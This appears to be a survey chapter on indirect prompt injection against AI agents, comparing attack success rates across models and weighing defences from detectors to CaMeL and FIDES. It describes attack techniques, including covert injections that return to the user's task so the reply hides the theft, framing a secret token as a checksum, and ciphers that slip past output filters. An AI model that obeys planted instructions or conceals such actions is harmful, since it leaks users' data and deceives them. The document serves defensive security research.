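Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports the chance of success within one attempt and within 15. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's figures for other models too:

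| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The figures come from Anthropic, whose own models take the first four places. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, Anthropic also helped develop the benchmark, together with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI testing institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models did too well for the results to be informative. Because the set of attacks is fixed, it can't adapt to a new model. Gray Swan also gives each developer the competition attacks on that developer's own models. This helps the developer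 fix those models, but its later models may then do better on similar attacks than on new ones.

Gray Swan's benchmark tests Opus 5 in simulated settings. Anthropic also tested the model as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Because that test covered the model and the software together, a developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without Anthropic's software may not get the same result.

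Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that protect its customers, so those results should reflect the model more than the software around it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no attack success rate, number of attempts or description of the test. Astra may well be better than Sol, but readers can't tell from the overview whether its rate is closer to Sol's 20% or Opus 5's 2%.

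Sol's results are a reason for caution about gains that a developer measures with its own tests. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One technique, which plants fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so training against known attacks seems to have helped mainly with those attacks.

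Small open models, which a company can run on its own computers, resist these attacks far less well. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks planted in the tickets, alerts and logs that an agent reads when it manages a computer network. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs, with one attempt per run and no defence. The test stops at the agent's first tool call, and all three models are old, but companies still use models of this size because they are cheap and keep data in-house.

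Nor do low rates for planted instructions carry over to forged facts, as Choi and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

### Attacks the user can't see in the reply

The bookkeeper's assistant didn't mention the theft. If it had told her that it sent the bank statement, she could have called the bank. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed splitting the overall rate into an overt success rate, for attacks that the agent's final reply reveals, and a covert success rate, for attacks that it doesn't. The two add up to the attack success rate.

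GPT-4o judged whether each reply gave the attack away, for example by mentioning an account number that the user had never supplied. Its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample. Among 2,087 successful injections from existing attacks, the agent stopped after the injected task and wrote its reply in 71% of the overt cases, where the reply gave the attack away. In 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's request before replying. The reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

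An attacker can exploit this by also asking the agent to finish the user's job. ChatInject, which imitates the markers between conversation turns, succeeded in 32.1% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 2.6% were covert. When Lee and colleagues added a request to return to the user's task, the covert rate rose to 26.3%. The request raised the covert rate for every attack they tried on every model. With their own attack, the rate ranged from 17.9% on GPT-4o-mini to 38.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

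All four models in the study were well behind the best models of 2026, and each test ended with the agent's first reply. In actual use, a user might notice missing money later, or see the injected step as it happens if the product shows the agent's work.

The Gray Swan competition has comparable figures for somewhat newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the judge in about 53% of those. The share that passed was 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5, so the more resistant Claude models were also more likely to reveal the attack in their replies when they took the harmful action. Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% therefore leaves out most of the attempts in which it took the harmful action. Dividing by 24% suggests that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts.

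## Training models and filtering text to resist injection

A company that wants to protect an existing agent without rebuilding it can mark text from outside sources, choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, screen each tool output with a detector, or clean the output before the model reads it. With any of these defences, the model still reads text written by strangers and chooses which tools to call.

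*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defences into six groups. Detection, prompt engineering and fine-tuning act on the text or the model. Runtime checking compares each tool call with the user's task, policy enforcement applies written rules to tool calls, and system design rebuilds the agent. The paper also classifies each defence by when it acts, whether it needs access to the model's weights, whether it relies on fixed rules or a model's judgement, and whether a person has to configure it or approve its decisions.

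Detection, prompt engineering and fine-tuning all depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic because they make a successful attack less likely but may miss some. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail.

Probabilistic defences help a good deal against fixed attacks. In Ji and colleagues' tests, attacks on an agent using GPT-4o succeeded in 23.7% of cases without a defence and 9.1% with LlamaFirewall, in which a second model judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. Most of these cases came from a test set called Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that this test set exaggerates attack success because it gives the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent didn't select them. When they removed that feature, the rate without a defence fell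 from about 70% to 9%. On AgentDojo alone, LlamaFirewall reduced the rate from 15.6% to 1.7%.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, changes the model's input without changing the model. The harness marks all text from outside sources, and the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey instructions in marked text. Microsoft describes three versions. Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text, datamarking puts a special character between all the words, and encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model can read but which looks nothing like a user's message. A simpler technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

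These methods add little overhead, but their effect on even a fixed attack is modest. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested AgentDojo's urgent-message attack on three open models. Delimiting reduced the attack's success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3 32B. Repeating the request lowered the rates more, to 14.8% and 16.9%. Neither method greatly reduced the agents' ability to complete tasks, and both improved it on gpt-oss-120b.

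Marking is weak because the markers are only more text for the model to interpret. If the bookkeeper's assistant receives every invoice between markers, it still has to decide whether a sentence about sending the bank statement is an order or part of how the supplier handles invoices. Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by the style of the text. A strict rule against following anything inside the markers would also block the helpful instructions in AgentDyn's tasks.

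### Training the model to rank and separate text

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, a way to teach a model a ranking of roles like the one in OpenAI's harmony format. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the model's developer automatically generates training examples in which system, user and tool instructions compete, and trains the model to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. The developer has to do this because it changes the model's weights, but the harness doesn't have to change.

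A ranking only helps when the model detects a conflict. The bookkeeper asked which invoices are due, and the planted email presents sending a bank statement as one step in processing them. If the model treats sending the statement as part of the bookkeeper's task, it detects no conflict.

StruQ instead trains the model to separate instructions from data. The developer reserves special separators for the data part of the input, then fine-tunes the model to answer only the real request, using examples that sometimes have instructions planted in the data. SecAlign uses examples with three parts: an input containing an injection, a desirable response that does what the user asked, and an undesirable response that follows the injection. Training makes the desirable response more likely and the undesirable one less likely. Meta's open model, Meta SecAlign, uses an improved version of this method.

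Meta SecAlign's training reduced the average attack success rate on a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.9% to 11.8% in Ji and colleagues' tests. The agent still completed around 29% of its tasks, so the training did not make it less useful, though the model was weak to begin with. Ji and colleagues suspect that the remaining attacks succeeded because of the training material, which consisted mainly of question-answering documents. It did not include injections in tool results, which look different.

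### Detectors and the base rate

A detector estimates whether a tool output contains an injection, or sometimes whether the agent's next action results from one. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Others are general language models prompted to judge whether the text contains an injection. When a detector flags an injection, the harness can block the output, delete the suspicious part or alert someone. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear.

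Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If it screens a million outputs and one in 10,000 contains an attack, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless outputs. Only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *a* is the share of outputs that contain an attack, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless outputs it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

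*ra* / (*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Raising *r* to 100% hardly changes the result. For half the alarms to be right in this example, *f* would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs. Ji and colleagues measured false positive rates of around 10% for most of the defences that inspect text or actions.

A 1% false alarm rate can affect far more than 1% of tasks, because an agent may read dozens of outputs during one task. If each harmless output has an independent 1% chance of causing an alarm, a task with 30 outputs has a 26% chance of at least one. If an alarm blocks the output, the agent may be unable to finish. In Yu and colleagues' tests with no attacks, adding a detector from the company Protect AI reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3 32B completed from 83.5% to 37.1%.

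How a defense responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as how accurately it detects injections. Task Shield, one of the runtime checkers that Ji and colleagues tested, had a very high false positive rate but hardly reduced the number of tasks completed. When it suspects an injection, it prompts the agent to return to the user's task instead of stopping the agent.

Detectors also make errors of judgement that an attacker can exploit. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and an injection led the agent to try to create an account. LlamaFirewall detected that this didn't directly match the request, but allowed the action because the agent might need an account to get the data.

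### Cleaning and parsing tool outputs

A filter can rewrite an output instead of blocking it, so a false alarm may remove only a sentence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a second language model, called the Sanitizer, between the tools and the agent. It receives the user's task and the tool's output, and returns the output without anything that looks like an injection. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. With no attack, the Sanitizer lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 83% to 74%. Under attack, it raised the share from 50% to 69%, because the agent no longer lost facts or got diverted.

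Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer caught 99.5% of attacks and never raised a false alarm. The second result is hard to extend to daily use, where attacks may be rare. Even if a test of 1,000 harmless outputs produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, if one output in 10,000 contained an attack, there would be about 30 false alarms for every real attack.

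They then attacked their own defence in three stages, using AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. The standard attack never worked. Templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a language model with information about the defence, which revised its attacks over ten rounds, brought the total to 30%. The total against PromptArmor, which finds and deletes suspicious passages, was 75.5%. The Sanitizer probably did better because it rewrites the output and so depends less on recognising particular phrases. But it is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, and a determined attacker could try many more than ten rounds.

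Yu and colleagues try to avoid having to recognise attacks. When the agent calls a tool, their system first has the model specify what data the tool should return, in what format, and within what limits. A model then extracts only that data from the tool's output. If the agent needs an invoice's due date, for example, any sentences planted in the invoice are left out. For tasks that need a long text, such as summarising an email, the system also gives the text to a model and checks whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the system removes the words that caused the call.

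With both checks, AgentDojo's urgent-message attack succeeded in at most about 0.5% of cases on all three models. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3 32B completed when there was no attack, from 83.5% to 45.4%. Yu and colleagues tested no attacks designed against their method. They also point out that it doesn't stop planted values. For example, if someone writes that the doctor's email address is the attacker's, the address passes because it has the right format. Choi and colleagues used this kind of forged fact in agent data injection.

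### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Most of these results come from attacks that the researchers chose in advance. In October 2025, a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they broke 12 defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, Meta SecAlign, four detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) and two defences that rely on a secret (Data Sentinel and MELON). The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output.

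Every attack ran as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to work out which changes to the text would help.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write injections, rewarding it for those that come closest.
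- A search attack has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case.
- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo cases. These are the results for agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with AgentDojo's urgent message as the fixed attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
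|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% with the search attack. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ, Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers in every case tested, and RPO in 98%. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

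Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task, so repeating the user's request only gave the agent more reason to do it. The texts that got past detectors read like ordinary office policy, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine emails. Successful attacks on StruQ usually imitated a system message.

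MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, the tool output probably caused it. The search attack found texts that told the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising, so the harmful call appeared only in the original run. Ji and colleagues wrote a similar conditional attack by hand, without optimising it, and it raised the success rate against MELON only from 0.95% to 4.5%. They used GPT-4o rather than Gemini, but much of the difference between the two attacks' results probably reflects how hard each attacker tried.

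The defences that helped mostly increased the number of tries an attack needed. The search attack typically needed 13 tries to beat Gemini without a defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Human contestants beat all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack attempted, while the search attack beat 69%. However, many contestants worked on each scenario. MELON made the contestants' work much harder. On one task, it cut their success rate per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%.

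Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker strong advantages. They let the search attack see the agent's responses and the detector's confidence score after each try, and they did not limit its computing power. The man who emails the bookkeeper gets no feedback like this from her assistant, but he may be able to practise on his own copy of the same product if he can find out which one she uses.

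### The same theft in different words

An attacker may not need an optimiser. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a fake secret token and a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted address. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page containing text meant to make it send the token elsewhere. They tried ten kinds of openly worded attack 20 times each, and none worked.

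They then reworded one attack to present the token as an ordinary part of the job. One version called it a checksum for the summary, a short code for checking that data arrived intact. Another called it a configuration value, and others sent it to an address that looked like the trusted one. The eight versions succeeded in 40.0% of attempts overall, and in 31.9% when Rahman and Kim repeated the test. Two versions worked every time.

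Small changes in wording mattered as much as the idea behind an attack. Five paraphrases of the checksum attack had success rates between 0% and 100%, and Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tries three of them has about a 96% chance that at least one works. By contrast, thirteen new attack ideas failed in all 130 attempts, although some of them worked when inserted into a page that had already succeeded, so a working page is worth reusing.

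Removing the confidentiality policy raised the success rate of the reworded attacks from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be chance. Adding a ban on sending the token "in any form" brought the rate to zero, but the attacks succeeded in 48.8% of attempts under a policy that listed forbidden behaviours without that phrase. A separate model that only had to judge whether a page asked for a secret flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. Its prompt described exactly this kind of attack, so a general detector would probably do worse.

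Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its own software. The reworded attacks succeeded in 32.5% of attempts with SecAlign and in 21.2% without any defence. This shows that SecAlign left the model vulnerable to reworded attacks, but not that it made things worse, because each figure comes from a single run and the two runs of the GPT-4o test had differed by about 8 points. SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 attempts, while the undefended model obeyed every time, which suggests that Rahman and Kim had set it up correctly. However, SecAlign's developers trained it to follow text instructions, not to guard a secret in an agent with tools.

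Filtering what leaves the agent had the same problem. A filter that looked for the token in outgoing messages failed when the page asked the model to write the token backwards. After Rahman and Kim taught the filter to undo several encodings, another simple cipher got past it every time. The only defences that worked were those that didn't depend on recognising the text, such as a list of permitted destinations or a design in which the part of the agent that reads the page never has the secret. The agent took only one step in these tests, so they don't show how well such defences work over a long task.

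### Can training reduce the risk enough?

Developers have reported real gains, including lower attack success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and, for one technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finished products may resist injection better than the models inside them. When Rahman and Kim tried their reworded pages on ChatGPT itself, none of the 48 attempts worked, though they couldn't tell which part of the product had stopped them.

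Developers often judge defences by fixed attacks, and there is a case for doing so. Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about the target system, so ready-made templates are their most practical choice. The crude injections that Google and others found on the open web fit this view. But Ji and colleagues also warn that fixed tests probably overestimate how robust defences are.

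The critics judge these defences as computer security designers would, assuming that the attacker knows the design. On this view, a low success rate for known attacks gives "a false sense of security", as Nasr and colleagues put it, because attackers will write new ones. David C of the NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have a proper fix. The results for the newest models don't settle the matter, because Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 come from a fixed set of attacks and don't measure how well 800 tries tuned to that model would work.

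Each side concedes a good deal. Microsoft calls indirect injection an inherent risk of current language models and designs its products on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They also accept that image classifiers have become meaningfully more robust when developers train them on new attacks, continually generated against the current version of the model. Even then, the protection extends only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI took a step toward this method by training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and Sol's small gain on the Gray Swan benchmark suggests the same limit.

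The remaining disagreement is largely about how much harm a rare failure can do. If the bookkeeper's assistant can only draft replies for her to read, a model that follows the instructions in one planted email in 500 may be good enough. If it can send bank statements on its own, the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on training or a filter to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

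## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

The bookkeeper's company may still want an assistant that can send documents by itself. It then needs ordinary code that refuses a harmful call even after an attacker has fooled the model. Researchers call such defences out-of-band because the check runs outside the text that the model reads. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the underlying principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

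### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

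Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, which the controller runs without showing that model the text. The privileged model then outputs a command to have the quarantined model summarize VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary before the bookkeeper sees it. An instruction hidden in the email could spoil the summary but couldn't start a tool call.

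Willison allowed one exception. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer if the controller has checked that it comes from a fixed list. A category such as "invoice" or "complaint" cannot contain an instruction.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can still get text to the privileged model by persuading the user to paste it in.

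### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current models. They recommend agents that can do less and describe six patterns for building them, including Willison's.

In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results, so text planted in the results can't affect it. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

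In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model can read tool results, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. If a user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

When a task involves many documents, the map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model without tools. For example, if an agent is collecting the month's invoices, each model only classifies its file as an invoice or not, and the agent then gathers the matching files. A malicious file can at most be wrongly included among the invoices, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real invoice.

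The context-minimisation pattern deals with attacks in the user's own message. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's request into a database query, then remove the request from its context before writing the answer, so a hidden demand for a huge discount doesn't affect the quote.

Code-then-execute extends the two-model pattern. The planning model writes a complete program that calls the tools and the reading model, as in Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025).

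### CaMeL, from request to policy check

CaMeL's developers set out to fix a flaw in the two-model pattern. The quarantined model can't call tools, but it supplies values that go into tool calls. Suppose the planner needs Bob's email address to send him a document. If an attacker has planted text in the file that contains the address, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The planner sees only a variable name, so it would send the document to the attacker. Willison (2025) accepted this criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and explained how CaMeL works.

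In the developers' example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner reads this request and none of the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = get_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", notes, type=email)
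title = ask_reader("Find the document Bob wants", notes, type=text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When a line requires understanding text, the interpreter calls the reader model, which has no tools and must answer in the requested format.

The interpreter also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one recording where the value came from and the other who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the address is labeled as coming from the notes. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though unlike Hardy's capabilities they grant no access themselves.

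Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The function allows or denies the call and returns a reason. For example, a policy for sending email might require that the recipient be an approved contact who may read the attachment.

When the notes are genuine, the reader returns Bob's usual address and the name of the document. The interpreter fetches the document, confirms that Bob is an approved contact and is allowed to read it, and sends the email.

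Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes giving a new address for Bob. The reader returns the attacker's address, which is correctly formatted. The planner wrote the program without reading the notes, so the attacker can't change it to add a step that searches the inbox. At the last line, the recipient fails the policy check because it isn't an approved contact. The interpreter doesn't send the document, and it can ask the user to approve or refuse the call.

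The same thing would happen if Bob really had changed his address. CaMeL guarantees that the question comes up, but the user has to find out which address is right.

The design also improves privacy, because the company that supplies the planner sees only the user's request. The reader has the easier job, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer.

### The labelling rule in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that uses information-flow control, an older computer security method. The method labels data when a program first reads it and updates the labels as the program combines the data. In FIDES, each value has a trust label (trusted or untrusted) and a secrecy label that lists the people allowed to read it.

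A result takes the lowest trust and the strictest secrecy of its inputs. If one input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. For inputs *x* and *y*,

readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

The rule also applies to models. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of the input a model used, so its answer gets the labels of everything in that input.

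Each tool call must meet the requirements for that tool. The basic policy for a tool with real consequences, such as one that makes payments, requires that the decision to call it and all its arguments be trusted. For a tool that sends data out, everyone who will receive the data must be on the data's list of readers. Once the bookkeeper's assistant has read the planted invoice, everything its model writes is untrusted, so a call to send the bank statement to the attacker fails the trust requirement. It also fails the secrecy requirement, because the attacker isn't on the statement's list of readers.

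Costa and colleagues point out that the secrecy check alone doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but limits what the attacker can gain. With the trust check alone, the agent can send data to someone who isn't on the list only if no untrusted text has influenced the call, in which case the user probably intended to send it.

A developer can also set requirements for individual arguments. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, since users often want an agent to send someone the results of a web search.

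#### Hiding text and asking narrow questions

This rule blocks much legitimate work in an ordinary agent, because one email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables, as in Willison's design, while leaving trusted ones visible to the planner. The planner might see the date of a bank transaction but only a variable name in place of the description that the other party wrote.

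Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner asks a reader model without tools whether the emails contain an invitation, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. If the planner sees a yes, it has the reader put the event's details in a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

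The yes or no still comes from untrusted text, so a strict policy would block the calendar call. FIDES therefore also records a value's type in its label, which lets a looser policy accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because it carries only one bit of information. An attacker could get a false meeting added to the calendar but couldn't fit an instruction into the answer. The policy would still reject a string from the same source, because a string could contain an instruction.

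*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the two-model pattern. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program first, while the FIDES planner chooses one call at a time, so it can more easily act on such answers.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the strongest of the benchmark's standard attacks. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without its checks carried out 21, about as many as an agent that simply switched off tools it didn't need for the task. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected them and decided that none was a real success. In some such cases, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy had blocked.

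The ordinary agent also had no real failures once the researchers added the checks. The security therefore came from the checks, and the variables and reader model were there to let the agent finish more of its work. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
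| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four applications, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did worse in travel because most travel tools could run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mixed up the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised the completion rate in travel to 68%. With o1, FIDES completed about 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks.

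The zero result depends on how the data is labelled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field where the benchmark ever plants an attack. This gave their agents advance information about where attacks could appear, which a company labelling its own data would not have. Any field the company wrongly marked as trusted would be open to attack.

CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives these figures for OpenAI's o3 and notes that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. FIDES also needs extra model calls, but Costa and colleagues did not try to make it efficient.

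A loss of seven points is small, but CaMeL did much worse in tests by other teams, and it completed no tasks on AgentDyn. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026) reports that many defences similarly score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside content, but fail when the agent has to reason about that content.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the steps depend on what the app lists. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and over 40% of its banking and workplace-chat tasks.

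Narrow questions help with some of these tasks, such as the meeting invitation, but they help less when the outside text legitimately decides what the agent should do. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With FIDES, reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended. Paying an invoice raises the same problem, because the amount and the account number come from the supplier.

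The usual answer is to have the user approve the call, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user, who also has a stream of requests to click through. According to the adaptive evaluation paper, the deepest open problem in the field is the lack of any principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

### Parameter poisoning

An attacker who can't add a tool call may still be able to change a value inside a call the user wants. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay someone whose account number is in a protected record. The attacker puts a different account number in other text the agent reads, and the agent uses the correct tool but sends the money to that account.

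They built 144 pairs of test cases on AgentDojo, each with a clean and an attacked version of the same task. The attacker could change content such as email bodies, reviews and transaction notes, but not protected records. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a call the agent actually made. The table shows the results for an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

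| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| MELON | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.8% | 0.7% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 9.0% |

Defences such as MELON, which look for an unexpected instruction or tool call, did badly because the attack needs neither. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks because it checks where each argument came from, but the agent completed fewer than half its normal tasks. Results were similar with GPT-4o, where CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 57.6% without a defence to 2.1%, and the share of tasks completed from 81.9% to 39.6%.

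AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own defence, aims to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by judging trust separately for each task. Before checking any values, it determines which sources are acceptable for which facts in the request. For example, a review may be an acceptable source for what guests thought of a hotel but not for where to send a payment. AuthorityFlow then traces each argument in a tool call back to the text that produced it. The call runs only if that text supports the value and comes from a permitted source.

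When the researchers replaced these task-specific decisions with fixed trust in each source, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 59.7% of its normal tasks. This suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks under systems like CaMeL comes from labels that don't depend on the user's request.

However, AuthorityFlow relies on a second language model to make these judgements, so it lacks the guarantee that deterministic code provides. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 24.3% of attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues leave the judge's resistance to more elaborate deception to future work. Blocking a poisoned value also leaves the task unfinished. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of user tasks with blocking alone and 58.3% when a further step proposed a corrected value.

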